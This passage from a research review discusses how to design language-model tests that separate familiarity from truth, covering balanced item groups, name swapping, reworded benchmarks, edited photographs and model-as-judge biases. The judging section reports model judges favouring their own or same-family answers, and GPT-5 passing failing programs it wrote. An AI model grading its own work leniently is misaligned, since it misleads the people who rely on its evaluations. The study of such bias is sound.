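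Wei and colleagues placed invented biographies in a model's original training data, which avoids the problem of timing, but no other text contradicted those biographies. To learn how often a falsehood must appear before a model accepts it over a competing truth, researchers would have to insert both versions throughout pretraining and vary their proportions. The figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents can't be applied to web data, because it comes from models trained on only one version.

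## Designing tests that separate familiarity from accuracy

Suppose a test has 90 familiar true statements, 10 unfamiliar true ones, 10 familiar false ones and 90 unfamiliar false ones. Labeling every familiar statement true and every unfamiliar one false would get 180 of the 200 right, or 90%. If the test had 50 statements in each group, the same rule would score 50%.

A model that has learned some of the relevant facts might be right 95% of the time when familiarity points to the correct answer and 60% of the time when it points to the wrong one.

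| | 90, 10, 10 and 90 statements | 50 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| "True if familiar" | 90% | 50% |
| The model | 91.5% | 77.5% |

The first test barely distinguishes the model from the rule. The second test does distinguish them, but the experimenter has to either find enough familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths or design the test to work without them.

### Balancing the groups

One low-effort approach is to sort the questions of an existing test. McKenna and colleagues sorted the inference problems in their main dataset and in RTE-1, an older and more varied test, by whether attestation pointed to the right answer. On RTE-1, GPT-3.5 scored 84.6 where attestation helped and 47.5 where it misled, but PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4. PaLM had lost almost 48 points on the main dataset. The size of the gap therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and one balanced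 test can't measure a model's reliance on familiarity in general.

Building a balanced test from scratch takes more work. If only 10 of every 200 statements are familiar falsehoods, an experimenter has to collect 1,000 statements to get 50 of them. The groups will also differ in ways besides familiarity and truth. Familiar falsehoods are mostly myths, which people often correct in print, while unfamiliar truths are mostly obscure details. Because the experimenter balances only the proxy for familiarity, any flaw in the proxy carries over to the test.

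### Changing the names

Swapping the names in a statement makes it unfamiliar without a search for obscure facts. McKenna and colleagues did this using software that assigned each name to one of 48 types, such as person or location. They drew rare replacements from the bottom 5% of names in a collection of news articles and common ones from the top 5%.

They also checked that the swap worked. With placeholders such as "location X", GPT-3.5 judged only two of the conclusions to be attested, and LLaMA and PaLM only a few percent. Yet GPT-3.5 scored 48 points lower on the problems where attestation had originally misled it than on those where it had helped, compared with 74 points lower with the real names. If the groups stayed the same, as they presumably did, the remaining gap must come from some other difference between them, such as their verbs, and not from remembered facts about the names.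 Removing the names also seems to have made the models rely more on verb frequency. Across the three models, the average gap between problems where verb frequency helped and those where it misled grew from 10.1 to 16.1 points.

Swapping names works in tests of inference, where the names don't affect the logic, but not in tests of recall. For example, replacing Paris with Lima in "Paris is in France" makes the statement false.

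Dies and colleagues used invented names, which avoid the question of how rare a name has to be but take more work to create. The Noise control in their prompt experiments consists of 100 true statements, 50 from each of the other two subjects. Comparing this control with the invented context helps separate the effect of invented names from that of a long, off-topic prompt.

The main limitation of invented names such as Norminsk is that no statement about them is true unless the experimenter supplies the fact in the prompt or in training. Tests that use them can therefore show that a model says "true" too readily, but not that it rejects unfamiliar truths. Testing for that requires real but obscure facts.

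### Rewording questions and writing fresh ones

If a model answers a published question correctly only because it memorized the wording, it should do worse when the wording changes. Opoku and Banahene (*CleanScore*, 2026) tested five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge. They used another language model to draft two new versions of each question with the same facts and answer. The models' accuracy on the published wording ranged from 2.5 points lower to 4.5 points higher than on the new versions, and no difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

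A new version can also be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memory. Opoku and Banahene describe a 2026 analysis by Xiao and Cheng in which models with no known exposure to HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, did about 21 points worse on paraphrased questions. To estimate this effect in their own test, Opoku and Banahene wrote 100 questions that had never been public and reworded those too. That was too few for precise estimates, so a good control requires writing more questions.

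Opoku and Banahene then tested how much memorization their method could detect by training four models on the published wording of 100 questions. Compared with questions left out of this training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on new versions the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings would show only the 6-point difference. They estimate that this comparison misses about 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. Their finding of no clear difference in the five models is therefore weak evidence that those models had not seen the questions.

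This is also evidence that exposure to one wording can help with others. But in the *Hubble* experiment, training on paraphrased MMLU questions did not help a model answer the originals. The results may differ because Opoku and Banahene's extra training concentrated on a small set of questions, whereas *Hubble* mixed its paraphrases into a much larger collection.

If a multiple-choice question is reworded but its options stay the same, as they did for ARC, a model that memorized the correct option can still pick it.

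Writing new questions of the same kind also removes the memorized answers. GSM1k did this for school arithmetic in 2024. According to Opoku and Banahene, some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others showed almost no drop. But new questions may differ in difficulty, and they still resemble the old ones in style, so a model can benefit from training on similar problems.

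Changing only the numbers in a problem takes less work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of a problem from one template, as evidence of contamination. Models' scores varied when only the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the problem included an irrelevant clause. That drop is poor evidence of memorization, because a distracting clause makes a problem harder even for someone who has never seen the original.

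Opoku and Banahene also cite a 2025 comparison of 20 ways to update a test, by Sun and colleagues (not the Sun who studied the spread of "vermilion"). Across five tests and ten models, no method that preserved a question's meaning was consistently better than leaving the test unchanged. An experimenter may therefore have to choose between questions that stay comparable with the originals and questions that memory can't help with.

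### Recent events and fiction

Questions about events after a model's training data ends are unlikely to be familiar. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, took a similar precaution by using only programming problems dated after January 4, 2025. The models they tested include GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came out later that year, so some of the training data may still have included these problems. Any such test also stops being useful as developers train new models on more recent data.

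A test that uses true and false reports of recent events can't show what a model does when familiarity and truth conflict, because both kinds of report are equally unfamiliar. A model may also guess correctly, for example because the favourite won an election. Pairing each real event with an equally plausible one that did not happen would help to detect such guesses, because a model without any relevant information should accept both about equally often.

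Fictional statements are easier to interpret if the experimenter asks two questions, one about the story and one about the world. For example, the experimenter could ask whether "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" is true in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and whether it is true in the real world.

| In the cartoon? | In the real world? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model knows the story and treats it as fiction |
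| Yes | Yes | The model knows the story but treats it as fact |
| Unsure | No | The model doesn't know the story, but doubts that the place exists |
| Unsure | Unsure | The model recognizes neither the place nor the fiction |

Dies and colleagues have labels for whether a statement is true in the story and whether it is true in the world, but they ask the model only whether the statement is correct, so it could reasonably answer either question. Someone would also have to check each story. Mentioning the cartoon reveals that the place is fictional, though asking the two questions in separate conversations would reduce that problem. Adding a statement that is false in the story, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Atlantic, would show whether a "yes" reflects knowledge of the cartoon or a tendency to agree.

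### Edited photographs

An edited photograph can conflict directly with what a model remembers. For *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered well-known news photographs, film stills, paintings and other images. Most of the edits contradict a recorded fact, for example by adding a jet airliner to a campaign print from 1900. Others replace the face of a public figure, such as John F. Kennedy, with a synthetic one.

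Bao and colleagues tested 36 models on 1,507 edited images and 474 untouched ones, asking whether each image was authentic and why. The untouched images prevent a model from scoring well by calling every famous picture fake. Another control is a set of 148 edits that contradict no known fact, such as replacing one unnamed bystander with another. If models found those as easily as the rest, they would be detecting traces of the editing software.

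The main score is the share of edited images for which a model identifies either what was changed or which fact the change contradicts. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 46.6%, and 55.1% when told to check the image against its knowledge. The next best model, GPT-5.6, scored 36.0% with the same instruction. Without that instruction, no model scored above 2% on the control edits, so success on the other edits probably came from knowledge.

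When Bao and colleagues asked who was in a picture from which they had removed a public figure's face, six models named that person at least half the time, with a highest rate of 72.7%. A model that names the person may still have noticed the edit, since it may be identifying the occasion. If it also calls the picture authentic, that is stronger evidence that it missed the edit. Qwen3-VL-235B did both for 53.8% of these images and Gemini-3.8-Flash for 32.6%.

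An inability to tell the faces apart doesn't fully explain the errors. When Kimi-K3 saw only the faces, it could tell the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases, but it still judged the full photograph authentic in 63.6% of those 55.

Another experiment used 145 pictures in which someone away from the main figure was altered. Adding a correct caption with the event and date helped no model identify the edit in more than two additional pictures. Bao and colleagues then cropped away the familiar scene but kept the caption and the edited part. All 21 models that usually recognized the pictures and could detect at least a tenth of the edits now identified more of them. For example, Kimi-K3's rate rose from 2.1% to 8.3% and Gemini-3.8-Flash's from 33.1% to 44.8%.

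Cropping also makes the altered figure a larger part of the image, which could by itself make edits easier to detect. Bao and colleagues point out that models that rarely recognized the pictures gained almost nothing from the same crop, but those models identified almost no edits in either version and may have been too weak to benefit. Uncropped pictures provide some further evidence, because among models that usually recognized the scenes, the odds of detecting an edit were about a third lower in scenes they recognized than in those they did not. Together, these results make it likely that recognizing a famous picture interferes with checking it, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

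*Mandela-Bench* also shows why a test needs authentic items. Telling Qwen3-VL-235B to check the facts raised its detection of edited images from 34.4% to 63.7%, but its accuracy on unedited images fell from 90.7% to 70.0%. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished edited from unedited images, was about 0.9 in both cases, so the instruction mainly made the model more likely to label any image fake. It did identify the specific change more often, though, in 26.9% of edited images, up from 18.1%.

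### When a model is the judge

Researchers often use a language model to grade answers, and the model may favor familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared model judges' choices between two chatbot answers with people's choices. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

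To investigate why models prefer their own writing when judging answers, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity under the judge. GPT-4's perplexities weren't available, so they used open models. Four of the six original judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and so did the newer Llama models they added. For those four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. This suggests that the preference may arise because a model finds its own text predictable.

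Later studies give partial support. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models and compared different judges' support for the same answers, to avoid confusing favouritism with quality. Answers by Qwen models, for instance, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Across the families, the average advantage from a judge of the same family was 6.7 percentage points. Judges also assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family. Adjusting for that difference reduced the advantage by 61%, but this doesn't show that predictability caused the favouritism, because predictable answers may share other qualities that raise the judge's support.

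Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that most model judges preferred answers in English to equivalent answers in other languages. In the model they analyzed in detail, perplexity explained only part of this preference, since the English answer still had an advantage when the difference in perplexity was held constant.

The evidence against a general preference for familiar text is also substantial. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a test of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared in blind judging after the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strict each judge was. But labelling identical material as the judge's own or another model's changed the scores,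 which familiarity with the material can't explain.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether later training increases judges' preference for predictable stories. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through that training and had each version write and judge short stories. Training made the stories more predictable, by up to 25% per token, but did not measurably increase this preference. The data are consistent with an increase of at most about 2.7 percentage points for an average pair of stories. These results concern taste in fiction, so they are weak evidence about whether a judge would mistake a familiar claim for a true one.

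In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested factual grading more directly. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to mark the candidate by whether it matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a different answer that the judge would consider wrong. A judge that followed the instructions should have done equally well with either reference. The table gives some results for science questions with a randomly chosen replacement.

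| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person rather than an obscure one, perhaps because a famous person is easier to recognize as a wrong answer, such as Elizabeth II in response to a question about goalkeepers. Facts that change quickly caused smaller drops than stable ones.

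In tests of familiarity, a weak judge could therefore mark a correct answer wrong because it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. This is especially likely for answers about recent events and answers that are true only in a story. Multiple-choice answers avoid the problem because a program can score them. Where a judge is necessary, the experimenter can replace some of the reference answers, as Lee and colleagues did, to check that the judge follows them.

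Clear criteria don't guarantee fair grading either. Pombal and colleagues had language models judge whether computer programs would pass tests, which the researchers could also run. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass failing programs it had written as failing programs from unrelated models. That ratio compares small error rates, since GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. It may also reflect repeated mistakes rather than familiarity, because a model that wrote faulty code may repeat the same faulty reasoning when it grades the code.

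### What to report

Developers often disclose little about their models' training data. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* cites an October 2024 review that found information about overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 prominent models. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one of them. None of the documents it examined covered all five.

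*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends keeping some questions private, testing for contamination and checking whether a test's source material occurs in common training collections. The last step is especially relevant to familiarity, because a newly written question about the Eiffel Tower can be absent from every training collection and still ask about a familiar fact.

Researchers studying familiarity and truth should state which proxy for familiarity they used and where they drew the line between familiar and unfamiliar. They should also report if the results change under a second proxy, such as page views instead of object probability.

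It should also give the answers separately for each group. Here are possible results for the invented model from the start of this section, with "neither" as a third option.

| Statements | "True" | "False" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, true | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Unfamiliar, true | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Familiar, false | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar, false | 5% | 35% | 60% |

The model's accuracy is 77.5% if "neither" counts as rejecting a statement, but 60% if only "false" counts as correct for a false statement. The full table shows that the model rarely calls unfamiliar true statements false. It mostly answers "neither", which is reasonable if it has never encountered them. Merging "false" and "neither", as Dies and colleagues do in their scoring, would hide this. Fictional and invented statements need their own rows because "neither" is the expected answer for them.

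Reporting acceptance of true and false statements separately lets us calculate d′, which measures how well the model tells them apart. In this example, d′ is about 1.9 for both familiar and unfamiliar statements, but the threshold for saying "true" is 1.4 standard deviations lower for familiar ones. We can't tell from either accuracy figure that familiarity made the model more likely to say "true" without affecting how well it tells true statements from false ones.

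The number of statements in each group also matters. With 50 statements, an acceptance rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 statements per group, and familiar falsehoods would again be the hardest to find.
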